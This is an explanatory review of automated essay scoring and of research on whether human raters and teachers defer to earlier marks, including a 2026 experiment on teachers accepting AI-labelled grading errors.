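# Do human overseers lose independent judgment when they routinely check machine scores?

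## How do human raters and scoring machines work together?

Automated essay scoring uses software to score writing on the same scale that a human reader would use. The first systems date from the 1960s. Testing programmes adopted the technique largely because of volume. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and each wrote two essays (Zhang, 2013, *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*). ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and the TOEFL test of English, kept people involved in scoring alongside software, as other large programmes did. The field now has more than two decades of experience with human and machine scores side by side.

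Many jobs now consist partly of checking a machine's output, and it is unclear whether people who do this every day keep forming their own view or gradually start endorsing the machine's. Essay scoring is a good place to look because the person and the software each give a numerical score to the same essay. But scoring programmes differ a great deal in what they let the person see.

### One essay, from rubric to reported score

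A student taking the TOEFL in 2026 might write a short post for an online class discussion. Long before test day, ETS staff wrote a rubric, which describes what a response must do to earn each score from 0 to 5. According to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025), staff grouped trial responses by quality, wrote down what separated the better from the worse, tried the draft rubric on a new sample and revised it.

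The rubric then goes to the raters (called markers or examiners in British sources), who score essays against it. TOEFL raters are mostly experienced teachers or language specialists. They train online, pass a certification test, and must pass a calibration test at the start of every session before they score anything that counts. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* treats calibration as a control on rater drift, a change over time in how severely or consistently a rater applies the same rubric.

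In 2013 a rater and a scoring engine (software that scores essays) would both have scored the student's writing, and ETS would have combined their scores. The current test relies more on the engine. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), the engine scores the writing responses, and human ratings are used to train and oversee it. People step in when the engine has low confidence in its score or cannot handle the response, and certified raters also review a random sample. Manna and colleagues write that more than one rater scores responses from each test taker, but they don't give the size of either group of responses or say whether the person can see the engine's score.

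The writing section is worth 20 raw points, up to five of them for the discussion post. Finally, a statistical conversion adjusts the total for the difficulty of that version of the test and turns it into a band from 1 to 6, in half steps.

### How a scoring engine is built

ETS's *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024) describes a process that starts with people scoring a set of responses. Developers train a model to replicate those scores, and analysts then test the model on a pilot and review it for fairness.

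The TOEFL engine works from measurable features of the text, such as the number of sentences, how common the words are, how closely the response resembles the question, and how many grammar and spelling errors it contains. For emails the features include hedge words, as a sign of politeness. In the simplest kind of engine the predicted score is a weighted sum:

ŝ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. Training picks the weights that minimize the squared differences between ŝ and the human scores over a large set of essays. A developer can also fine-tune a language model on past scores, which replaces the hand-picked features with the model's own representation of the text. Both methods train the model to predict the scores that raters gave.

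Scoring engines inherit the habits their raters share. We can treat a human score as the sum of what the rubric calls for, a shared habit (such as generosity towards long essays) and the random error of one reader on one day. The engine's features can't predict the random errors, so these mostly cancel out over many essays. Generosity towards long essays rises with length, so it becomes part of the weight the engine gives to length. The engine is therefore more consistent than any single rater but about as biased as the raters as a group. Zhang lists inherited bias among the main weaknesses of automated scoring.

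Fitting an engine to human scores also narrows the spread of scores. If an engine is fitted by least squares and its raw predictions correlate at 0.8 with the human scores, the predictions' standard deviation is only 0.8 times that of the human scores. Too many essays then get scores near the middle unless the testing programme stretches the scale afterwards.

Engines make some errors that no human rater would make. Zhang describes a 2001 experiment in which Powers and colleagues tried to fool an early version of e-rater, ETS's engine. E-rater gave its top score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest score possible. ETS has since fixed that flaw. A person reading the essay would catch such an error at once, but would find it much harder to catch a habit the engine learned from human raters, because the person probably has the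 same habit.

On ordinary responses, a fitted engine can come close to a human rater. Manna and colleagues had two people score 1,914 TOEFL writing responses. The two people's scores correlated at 0.85 with each other, and the engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of the two. This comparison favors the engine, because an average of two scores contains less random error than a single score. A third rater as consistent as the first two should correlate at about 0.88 with their average (0.85 divided by the square root of 0.925), so the engine is slightly behind a human rater.

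### Four arrangements

A programme that has both kinds of score can put them together in several ways, and these differ in what the rater sees.

Scoring software can serve as a hidden check on a human rater. The rater scores the essay without seeing any earlier score or comments, which is called a blind reading, and never learns the machine's score. The software scores the essay separately, and the programme compares the two scores. The machine's score is a check score, which never counts towards the reported result. If the two scores differ by more than a set limit, the discrepancy threshold, another person reads the essay. That further reading, together with the rule that settles the final score, is called adjudication. The GRE worked this way when Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) described it.

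The machine's score can also be contributory, meaning that the programme combines it with the score of a rater who again reads without seeing it. Zhang gives the example of weighting the two scores equally, or one third and two thirds, with extra raters where the scores are far apart. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for using this approach on the GRE essays. The rater must read blind because, if the rater copied the machine's score, an equally weighted average would equal that score.

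In a machine-first programme, software scores every essay and some are also sent to human raters, either because the software's confidence in its score is low or as a random sample. The current TOEFL and the state school tests in Texas broadly work this way. Most essays may never reach a human rater. Whether raters see the machine's score depends on the programme, but a rater who gets only difficult cases can guess that the software had low confidence in its scores for them.

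Finally, a person can see the machine's score for an essay and accept or change it. This is a sighted reading, one with an earlier score in view. Much machine marking in universities probably now happens this way. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, say that these systems are entering marking most commonly through staff prompting general-purpose models directly. A lecturer who asks a chatbot for a mark has its answer on the screen while deciding what to award.

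Only someone who sees a machine's score and approves it is reviewing the machine in the strict sense. Raters in hidden-check and contributory programmes judge the essay without seeing the machine's score, so if they agree with it, deference cannot be the reason. Their work is a useful baseline, but it is not evidence that people who routinely see machine scores are unaffected by them.

### What counts as independent judgment

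A rater's judgment is independent if the rater's score depends on the essay and not on the machine's score. If H(e, m) is the score a rater gives essay e after seeing machine score m, independence means that H(e, m) = H(e, m′) for any two machine scores m and m′.

Researchers can test for independence under this definition by showing the same essay to two similar groups of raters, one with a machine score of 3 attached and the other with a 5. If the groups' average scores are 3.8 and 4.2, a two-point change in the machine's score has moved the human score by 0.4, and the judgment is not fully independent. A blind reading always meets the definition because the rater has no machine score to respond to.

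High agreement between human raters and a scoring engine is not evidence that the raters depend on the engine's scores. Two competent readers should often agree on the same essay, and an engine fitted to human scores will share some of the raters' errors even when each score is assigned without access to the others.

Independence does not guarantee accuracy either, because an independent rater can still be erratic. Testing specialists judge accuracy against the true score, which is the average score an essay would get from very many independent readings. Nobody observes the true score directly, but testing programmes can estimate how far reported scores tend to be from it. ETS estimates that the GRE's writing measure as a whole has a reliability of 0.77, meaning that 77% of the variation in scores reflects true differences, and a standard error of 0.40 points on a six-point scale. If errors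 follow a bell curve, about a third of test takers get a score more than 0.4 points from their true one. The true score also includes any bias the raters share, so if they all overvalue long words, essays with long words will have true scores that are too high.

### Measuring agreement

Three statistics come up constantly in this literature. Exact agreement is the share of essays to which two scorers give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by no more than a small amount, usually one point, and it normally includes the exact matches. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

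QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the person gave score i and the machine gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each had given out the same totals of each score but assigned them to essays at random, and K is the number of possible scores. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

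Suppose a person and a machine each score 20 essays from 1 to 3. Expected counts are in brackets.

| | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Machine: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 3 (1) | 1 (3) | 1 (1) | 5 |
| Human: 2 | 1 (2) | 8 (6) | 1 (2) | 10 |
| Human: 3 | 0 (1) | 3 (3) | 2 (1) | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

Exact agreement is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and adjacent agreement is 95%. For QWK, each one-point gap counts as 1 and each two-point gap as 4 (the division by (K − 1)² cancels out). The observed total is 6 + 4 = 10 and the expected total is 10 + 8 = 18, so QWK is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44. The single two-point gap lowers QWK a lot. If the machine had given that essay a 2, exact agreement would still be 65% but QWK would rise to 0.59.

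If the machine instead gave every essay a 2, exact agreement would still be 50% and adjacent agreement would be 100%, but QWK would be zero. A machine that favors middle scores can therefore look fairly good on the two simpler measures.

### How well language models mark in 2026

The British study by Corsi and colleagues shows this on real student work. According to the University of Cambridge, 125 students volunteered 761 pieces of psychology coursework and exam writing that staff at Cambridge, Nottingham or Manchester Metropolitan University had already marked for the students' degrees. The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as they stood in March 2026. They tried 27 versions of the marking prompt on a fifth of the assignments, then ran each model with its best version on the remaining 608. They gave the models no marked examples, so the study tested general-purpose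 models rather than engines fitted to local marks.

The models' agreement with the human marks was moderate at best. The highest QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. A weighted average of the three models landed in the same degree class as the human mark 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers also disagree with each other, and older studies of British psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's rank correlation at Cambridge, 0.67, is within that range. The best single models at the other two universities reached 0.46 and 0.43, just below it.

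Models can do much better on narrower tasks. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, gave older models a few scored examples and had them score short emails by 30 learners of Chinese. The best model reached a QWK of 0.86 with one rater and 0.90 with the other, about the same as the raters' agreement with each other. The sample is tiny, but the gap between tasks suggests that a good result on one kind of writing is a poor guide to results on another.

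The most consistent finding in the British study was that machine marks bunched towards the middle. The average machine mark was about 61 out of 100, and two assignments that staff marked ten points apart were only 2.5 to 3 points apart in the machine's marks. On average, the machine marked work that staff gave less than 50 nearly 12 points too high, and first-class work (70 and above) about 12 points too low. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate study of 50 bioscience essays and two versions of ChatGPT.

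Some of this bunching would appear even with a perfect machine, because generous marking puts a few essays at the top of any set of human marks. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, which is plausible for university essays, a machine that returned exact true scores would shrink a ten-point human gap to six points on average, not three. Most of the bunching therefore seems to come from the models.

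The narrow spread of the models' marks was also hard to correct. Telling the models to use the full scale improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards restored the spread but increased the average error. A second model would not be much of a check on the first either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments. Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were unrelated.

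This makes machine marks hard for a lecturer to check before approving them. The marks most in need of correction belong to the best and worst work, and they do not look like mistakes. An outstanding essay marked 65 looks like a decent essay, and only a lecturer who has judged it separately has much reason to object.

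## Does seeing an earlier mark change the mark a second reader gives?

Seeing an earlier mark does change the mark a second reader gives, at least when the earlier mark comes from another person. British exam boards began testing this in the 1970s, and in five studies marks agreed more closely when the second examiner could see the first one's mark. The evidence on how strong the effect is and why it happens is patchier.

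Exam boards had a practical reason to study this question. A board divides its scripts (candidates' answer papers) among many assistant examiners, and senior examiners re-mark a sample of each assistant's work. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, explain that the senior examiner can see the first marks and any comments while re-marking. The board then decides whether to adjust the assistant's marks or have all the work marked again. If seeing a mark draws the senior examiner towards it, the check will make assistants look more accurate than they are.

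### Scripts with and without the first marks

In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of the same 200 scripts. Murphy had removed the original examiners' marks and comments from half of them. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, reports the results. When the original marks and comments were visible, the new marks correlated at 0.94 with the old ones and differed from them by an average of 2.74 marks, ignoring direction. When they had been removed, the average difference was twice as large, at 5.51 marks, though the correlation was still 0.87.

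Murphy used different scripts in the two conditions, so one set may have been easier to agree on. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, avoided that problem. She used 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked half the scripts with the original marks and comments visible and the other half without them. The halves were swapped between the two examiners, so every script got one sighted and one blind re-mark. Two assistant examiners also re-marked the scripts blind.

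In Greek, which was marked out of 60, the senior examiners' marks differed from the original by an average of 1.97 when they couldn't see the original mark and 0.67 when they could. Exact matches rose from 17% of scripts to 50%. English was marked out of only 40 but left much more to the examiner's judgment. The average difference there fell from 5.64 marks to 1.84 when examiners could see the original mark, and exact matches rose from about 3% to 36%.

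The English examiners also seemed to change their standard. When the two senior examiners couldn't see the original marks, their average mark was 3.2 above the original average. When they could see them, it was only 0.65 above. They mostly didn't raise the whole batch, though examiners who think a whole batch of marks is too low might be expected to.

The examiners don't seem to have saved time by looking at the earlier marks. They got through five or six scripts an hour in both conditions, although some had expected the annotated scripts to go faster. So they probably didn't just copy the marks without reading the scripts.

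### How strong is the pull?

A simple model puts these results on one scale. Let F be the earlier mark, B the mark an examiner would give if reading blind, and S the mark the same examiner gives after seeing F. Suppose that S lies some fraction of the way from B to F:

S = B + w(F − B)

The anchoring weight w ranges from 0, where the examiner ignores the earlier mark, to 1, where the examiner copies it. With a weight of two thirds, an examiner who would have given 18 but sees an earlier mark of 12 gives 14.

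No examiner can mark the same script both blind and sighted for the first time, but averages are enough to estimate w. Subtracting F from both sides gives S − F = (1 − w)(B − F). The average sighted gap is therefore (1 − w) times the average blind gap, and

w = 1 − (average sighted gap ÷ average blind gap)

For Murphy's examiners this is 1 − 2.74/5.51, or 0.50. Vidal Rodeiro's figures give two estimates in each subject, because the blind gap can come from either the seniors or the assistants.

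| Comparison | Sighted gap | Blind gap | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, senior examiners | 2.74 | 5.51 | 0.50 |
| Classical Greek, blind seniors | 0.67 | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Classical Greek, blind assistants | 0.67 | 2.16 | 0.69 |
| English, blind seniors | 1.84 | 5.64 | 0.67 |
| English, blind assistants | 1.84 | 4.49 | 0.59 |

These estimates assume that the blind and sighted readings involved comparable scripts and examiners. That is doubtful for Murphy's scripts, and the rows for assistants compare people of different seniority. The two rows for seniors are the best evidence, since the same people marked the same set of scripts both ways, and both give about two thirds. But there were only two seniors in each subject. With hundreds of scripts, the averages are fairly precise for those four people, but they are much weaker evidence about examiners in general.

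The model also assumes that the pull is the same on every script. If it isn't, the formula still gives an average w, in which scripts with a large blind gap count for more. But very different behaviour could produce the same average. An examiner with a weight of 0.67 might move two thirds of the way to the earlier mark every time, or might copy it on two thirds of the scripts and ignore it on the rest.

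Vidal Rodeiro's English results allow a rough test because she reported how often gaps of each size occurred. The middle rows below show how each kind of behaviour would have changed the seniors' blind marks, with results rounded to whole marks.

| English, senior examiners | Exact match with original | Gap of more than 4 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, actual | 2.5% | 51.5% |
| Sighted, if the pull were even | 14.5% | 4.5% |
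| Sighted, if they copied or ignored | 68% | 17% |
| Sighted, actual | 35.5% | 11.5% |

The results fall between the two. The seniors left many marks unchanged, changed others slightly, and changed some by a wide margin. One of the two seniors may also have deferred much more than the other, which the pooled figures would hide. In Greek, an even pull fits better. It predicts exact matches on 44.5% of scripts, and the actual figure was 50%.

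So w summarises how much disagreement disappears, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular script. It can also understate the effect on an examiner's overall standard. The English seniors' average generosity fell from 3.2 marks to 0.65, which gives a weight of 0.80 by the same formula.

### What a sighted second reading adds

Exam boards have sometimes had two people mark each script and averaged the marks, in the hope that their errors would partly cancel out. That works less well if the second person has seen the first mark. Under the model, the average of the two marks is

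(F + S)/2 = ((1 + w)/2)F + ((1 − w)/2)B

When w is two thirds, the first examiner's mark gets five sixths of the weight and the second examiner's own view gets one sixth, so the second reading the board pays for adds little independent judgment.

Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, tested how much averaging marks helps. He gave 100 scripts from GCSE English and 100 from Business Studies, a subject in the exams for older pupils, to both a blind group and a sighted group. In the sighted group, assistant examiners worked in pairs, and the second could see the first one's marks and comments. Fearnley compared both groups' marks with those of a senior examiner who had marked the scripts blind.

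Averaging two blind marks brought the result about 0.6 marks closer to the senior examiner's mark in each subject, on papers worth 54 and 55 marks. When the second examiner had seen the first mark, the gain was 0.4 marks in English and nothing in Business Studies. Fearnley had matched these pairs using the examiners' past records. When he paired the blind examiners at random, the gains were 0.8 and 0.7 marks.

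The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the comparison is loosely controlled because different people marked in the two groups. The Business Studies examiners who could see the earlier marks were more generous as a group, and averaging two marks cannot remove an error that both examiners share. Even blind second marking produced only small gains, and Fearnley doubted that they justified the cost of a second examiner.

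A more striking result comes from one senior examiner in Fearnley's sighted English group, who worked on scripts that already showed two assistants' marks. His marks correlated at 0.92 and 0.96 with theirs, and at 0.66 to 0.85 with those of the group's other 14 assistants, whose marks he had not seen. The marks of the senior examiner who worked blind correlated at only 0.71 and 0.84 with those of the same two assistants. The sighted examiner's average mark was also closer to the two assistants' averages than the blind examiner's was. The contrast was weaker in Business Studies, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.88 for the sighted senior examiner and 0.69 and 0.80 for the blind one.

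Seeing two sets of marks may have strengthened the effect on the senior examiner. But the second assistant had already seen the first assistant's marks, so the second set partly reflected the first.

### When the check flatters the person being checked

This matters most to an exam board in monitoring, where the board judges an assistant examiner by the gap between the assistant's mark and the senior examiner's. If the senior moves two thirds of the way towards the assistant's mark, a real disagreement of six marks shows up as two. A board that acts only on gaps larger than t will then miss any disagreement smaller than 3t. In Vidal Rodeiro's study of English scripts, she sent a script to the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking for the whole paper, if the two marks were more than four apart. Blind re-marking by seniors led her to send 103 of the 200 scripts, while sighted re-marking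 led her to send only 23.

Exam boards had signs from their own procedures that seeing an examiner's marks might influence a senior's. *The use of 'live' versus photocopied scripts in the first phase sample* (Meadows, 2006) describes a check at the start of marking that used five live scripts from each examiner's own pile and five photocopies. Meadows and Baird had reported in 2005 that examiners' marks differed more from their seniors' on the clean photocopies than on the live scripts, where the senior could see the examiner's marks. The photocopies also had marks set in advance, so the examiner had to match a fixed standard on them but only a supervisor's reaction on the live scripts.

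In *Exploring second phase samples*, Billington (2009) studied 12 examiners who marked an A-level physical education paper for AQA, an English exam board. Halfway through marking, each examiner chose some finished scripts and sent them, with marks and comments, to a team leader for re-marking. The examiners also marked two sets of clean scripts, one on screen and one on paper, which the principal examiner had already chosen and marked. Billington compared 15 scripts of each kind and expressed the gap between each examiner's marks and the senior marks as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

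The average gap was 3.1% in the usual sighted check, 7.0% on clean scripts marked on screen and 8.2% on clean scripts marked on paper. All 12 examiners looked most accurate in the sighted check. The two clean sets gave broadly similar results, so marking on screen probably doesn't explain the difference.

Billington then asked which figure was closest to the examiners' everyday work. The principal examiner re-marked 157 randomly chosen scripts from five of the examiners, with all the earlier marks removed. The average gap for these five was 8.9%, compared with 3.3% in the sighted check. One examiner had the second-smallest gap of the five in the sighted check, at 2.4%, so a board relying on that check would have had little reason to worry about them. On the random scripts, the same examiner had the largest gap, at 12.1%.

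Some of the difference has causes other than seeing the marks. Examiners picked their own scripts for the sighted check and knew the board would judge them on it, so they may have chosen their best work. They probably marked the clean sets later and with less care. The senior mark came from a team leader in one case and the principal examiner in the others, and examiners often agree more with their own team leader. Billington chose the five examiners for the second stage because their results had varied greatly between samples.

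She acknowledges a deeper difficulty, which is that the principal examiner re-marked the everyday scripts blind, and blind re-marking tends to produce larger gaps. If he had seen the marks, the sighted check would probably have looked about right. The study therefore can't establish how far the examiners were from the true score. It does give good reason to think that a sighted check understates how often two people would disagree if they marked the scripts separately, which a board needs to know before trusting one person's marks.

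The same problem affects the agreement figures that boards collect routinely. *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* (Curcin, 2010) found that correlations from sighted monitoring were generally above 0.95, including in A-level English. Meadows and Billington report correlations of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.76 when Murphy had the three written papers of a 1976 A-level English exam re-marked. Curcin describes this re-marking as blind. Exams and marking practices changed in between, so the contrast is only suggestive, but both sighted studies in Curcin's review accept that visible marks may have raised their figures.

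### Why sighted marks move closer

An examiner who sees the earlier mark can end up near it for several reasons, and not all of them involve a loss of judgment. The examiner may simply be following instructions. When a school in England challenged a result, the reviewing examiner was supposed to change a mark only if the original could not be justified. Under that rule, an examiner who would have given 14 but thinks the original 12 is defensible should leave it at 12. The formula would then give a high w even though the examiner's private opinion had not moved. Ofqual, which later compared the accuracy of four review procedures, cautioned that the older studies might not apply to reviews of this kind.

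The rule can't explain Vidal Rodeiro's results, though. Her examiners were to mark the scripts using the original exam's instructions, and they still moved about two thirds of the way to the earlier mark.

Reluctance to overrule a colleague is harder to exclude. Deference to rank seems unlikely, because most of the examiners who saw earlier marks in these studies were senior to the people who gave them. In most cases they were also re-marking old scripts for research, so changing a mark would have done the colleague little harm. But an examiner might give a fellow professional the benefit of the doubt, and no study varied whose mark the examiner believed it was.

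The remaining influences are the first mark itself and the comments beside it. A visible 12 may pull the second examiner's mark towards it, even if the examiner tries to ignore it. A comment may point to something in the answer that the second examiner would have missed, and changing one's mind for that reason is sensible. But comments can also mislead. Vidal Rodeiro cites Wilmut's earlier point that if the first examiner overlooks something important, the second becomes more likely to overlook it too.

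*Examiners' annotations* reports a related explanation from Laming that when the mark scheme leaves examiners unsure, they rely on whatever else is available, such as a previous examiner's notes. Vidal Rodeiro's results fit this explanation if the effect is measured in marks. Seeing the original marking reduced the average gap by 1.3 marks in Greek and by 3.8 in English, where the mark scheme left more to judgment. As a share of the gap under blind marking, however, the reduction was almost the same in both subjects.

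The sighted English marks correlated at 0.74 with the assistants' blind marks, compared with 0.68 for the seniors' blind marks. The comments may have taught the seniors something, but blending alone could explain the improvement. A blend of two people's marks tends to agree better with a third person's than a single mark does, and with a weight of 0.67, the model predicts a correlation of about 0.75 from this effect.

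The marks given by Fearnley's senior English examiner who saw earlier marks count against the view that examiners follow such marks only when they are informative. He had seen the marks of two assistants, one of whom was among those who agreed least with the rest of the group, with an average correlation of 0.69. An examiner who weighed evidence well should have discounted that assistant's marks, but his own correlated with them at 0.92. This is only one examiner, and the second assistant's similar marks may have made the first assistant's look more convincing.

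None of the five studies can separate the effect of the earlier mark from the effect of the comments, because the clean scripts had neither. In 1984 Wilmut tried removing only some of the marks and comments, but Curcin's review reports only the general result, that agreement was lower when examiners re-marked blind. The five studies compared a visible mark with no mark. None deliberately changed the earlier mark, as a direct test of independence would, so they don't show how far an examiner would have followed a wrong one.

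## Do people defer more when the earlier score comes from a machine?

People sometimes defer more to a score when they think it came from a machine. The best evidence is one experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed teachers a deliberately wrong mark and told some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Teachers deferred more to the mark that supposedly came from an AI, but the effect was modest and appeared only when the mark was too low.

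### One wrong mark, two labels

The experiment was an online survey of 1,339 teachers in Greek schools. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and then entered a mark. The researchers chose at random whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and whether it was too low or too high. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2.

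Goulas and colleagues measured the result with what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3 in either version. A teacher who raises it to 7 in the harsh version has a gap of 1.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
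| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

The adjusted difference comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same county and subject. It also allows for things like age, experience and how generously each teacher had marked a practice exercise. (The paper's text gives slightly different averages from its table. These are the table's.)

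The label made a difference in the harsh version, so at least some of these teachers were not judging independently.

### How big is the effect?

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger in the harsh version. They divided the adjusted difference, 0.300, by the average gap under the colleague label, 1.384. The unadjusted averages, 1.384 and 1.584, differ by only 14%. Both figures are defensible, since adjustment can remove chance differences between the groups, and the unadjusted difference of 0.2 points lies well inside the confidence interval. But that interval runs from about 8% to 36%, so the estimate of the effect's size is fairly imprecise.

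The AI label had a small effect on the marks teachers gave. The suggested mark was three points too low, and teachers who saw it labelled as AI ended up between 0.2 and 0.3 points further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. The colleague group was still 1.4 points away on average, although the screen showed them which answers were right.

The average gap also doesn't show how many teachers left the mark unchanged. The whole adjusted effect could come from an extra ten teachers in every hundred leaving the 5 alone instead of changing it to 8, or from every teacher correcting the mark by slightly less. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary of the research from Megalokonomou's university, describes the result as a substantial fall in the likelihood of correction. That would mean fewer teachers changed the mark, but the 22% is a change in the average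 gap.

Monash Business School reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the label. The estimated difference is close to zero, but its confidence interval runs from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger. That range includes the 0.300 found in the harsh version, so the experiment detected no effect on lenient marks but can't rule out one of that size.

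The effect of the error's direction is also less certain than it sounds. Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together and found a statistically significant difference between the two label effects. But if we treat the two estimates in the table as independent, they differ by 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, which would not be significant. The combined analysis makes different assumptions and may be more precise, but I would still want to see the asymmetry replicated in a new sample before basing a policy on it.

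Another reason to repeat the study is that its public registry entry doesn't mention separate harsh and lenient versions. Goulas and Megalokonomou registered it in December 2024 as *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. They planned to compare two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, and the main outcome was how close teachers' marks came to the first grader's. Averaging the two adjusted effects, weighted by the number of teachers, gives about 0.10 points. The rough interval, from −0.17 to 0.37, includes zero, so the evidence that the AI label matters depends on looking at the harsh version separately.

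### What the design leaves open

Both groups of teachers saw an earlier mark, so the experiment measures only what the AI label adds to the effect of seeing one. It doesn't show how large that effect is. It also can't be used to calculate an anchoring weight, because that requires the gap between the mark shown and the mark teachers would have given without seeing it. Teachers working alone might not all have given 8, because some may think that one wrong answer in five should lose more than two points.

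A general tendency to mark generously would also distort the comparison between the two versions, because it would move teachers towards the fair mark of 8 on the harsh script but away from the fair mark of 2 on the lenient one. This may be why the gaps were larger in the lenient version under both labels.

The task was unusually easy to check because Goulas and colleagues labelled every answer right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark. This isolates reluctance to overrule the source of the earlier score. Essay raters have no such labels, and Goulas and colleagues accept that uncertainty could make them either rely on the machine more or read more carefully.

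Each teacher also judged just one labelled script, in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes, so the results don't show how people behave when they check machine scores routinely. Someone who checks scores every day learns how often the machine is wrong, but these teachers had no record of its past accuracy.

### Which teachers deferred?

In the harsh version, the label effect was 0.463 points among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. In the opposite groups, the effect was small and not statistically significant. No group showed a significant effect in the lenient version.

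These results give some reason to doubt that familiarity with technology protects people from deferring to it. They are too weak to establish Monash Business School's interpretation, that the most capable users of AI are the least likely to challenge it. The effect was significant in one group and not in another, but its true size could be the same in both, and Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap.

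### Does perceived ability explain the effect?

After entering a mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tries to split an effect into the routes that produced it. The route through ability is a product:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the change in rated ability that the AI label causes, and b is the change in the fairness gap associated with each extra point of rated ability among teachers who saw the same label.

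In the harsh version, the indirect effect through the AI's perceived ability was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The indirect effect through its perceived responsibility was 0.143, or 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the authors tested the two routes separately and the ratings overlap. They suggest that teachers let the severe mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

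This explanation conflicts with another result in the same paper. It requires both a and b to be positive, so the AI label must raise rated ability. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which makes a negative. The product a × b can then be positive only if b is also negative, which would mean that teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place, the reverse of the explanation.

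The paper reports that the AI was rated less able than the colleague in both versions, but that the gap was smaller in the harsh one. It suggests that people read severity as a sign of competence. The smaller gap might help explain why the label mattered more in one version than in the other. But the mediation analysis compares the AI with the colleague within the harsh version, where the AI was still rated less able. Adjusting for teachers' backgrounds could in principle reverse the sign of a, though random assignment makes that unlikely. The main mediation table gives only the products, but other researchers can check the sign in the deposited data.

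The question order is a separate problem because teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark. The technology news site Silicon Canals notes that those who had accepted the 5 then had a motive to rate its source highly. Goulas and colleagues chose this order to keep the ratings from influencing the marks, and they call the mediation results suggestive. The label effect in the harsh version doesn't depend on these ratings, because the labels were randomly assigned, but the reason for the effect remains unknown.

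### Distrust in words, deference in practice

The Greek teachers were, on average, neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from −5 to 5) and slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes similar doubts among 19 American schoolteachers, who valued an AI system's quick written feedback in a pilot but distrusted its scores.

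The experiment shows that a group of teachers with a low average opinion of AI grading can still defer to it. Megalokonomou went further in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." But the experiment didn't compare distrustful teachers with trusting ones, so it can't show whether distrust made any individual teacher more careful.

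Judging by their comments, teachers may object to machine grading on moral grounds and still trust a machine to count correct answers. Of those who voiced reservations, three in four raised moral concerns, such as a machine's inability to take account of illness or trouble at home.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. The same people can show both, because a person who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good.

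Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found this pattern in an experiment that did include a condition without AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research platform to judge whether tutors' replies to a student who had just solved a maths problem were effective praise. Everyone judged 20 replies without help and further sets of 20 with an AI verdict, sometimes accompanied by an explanation. The researchers deliberately made the AI verdict wrong for four replies in each of these further sets.

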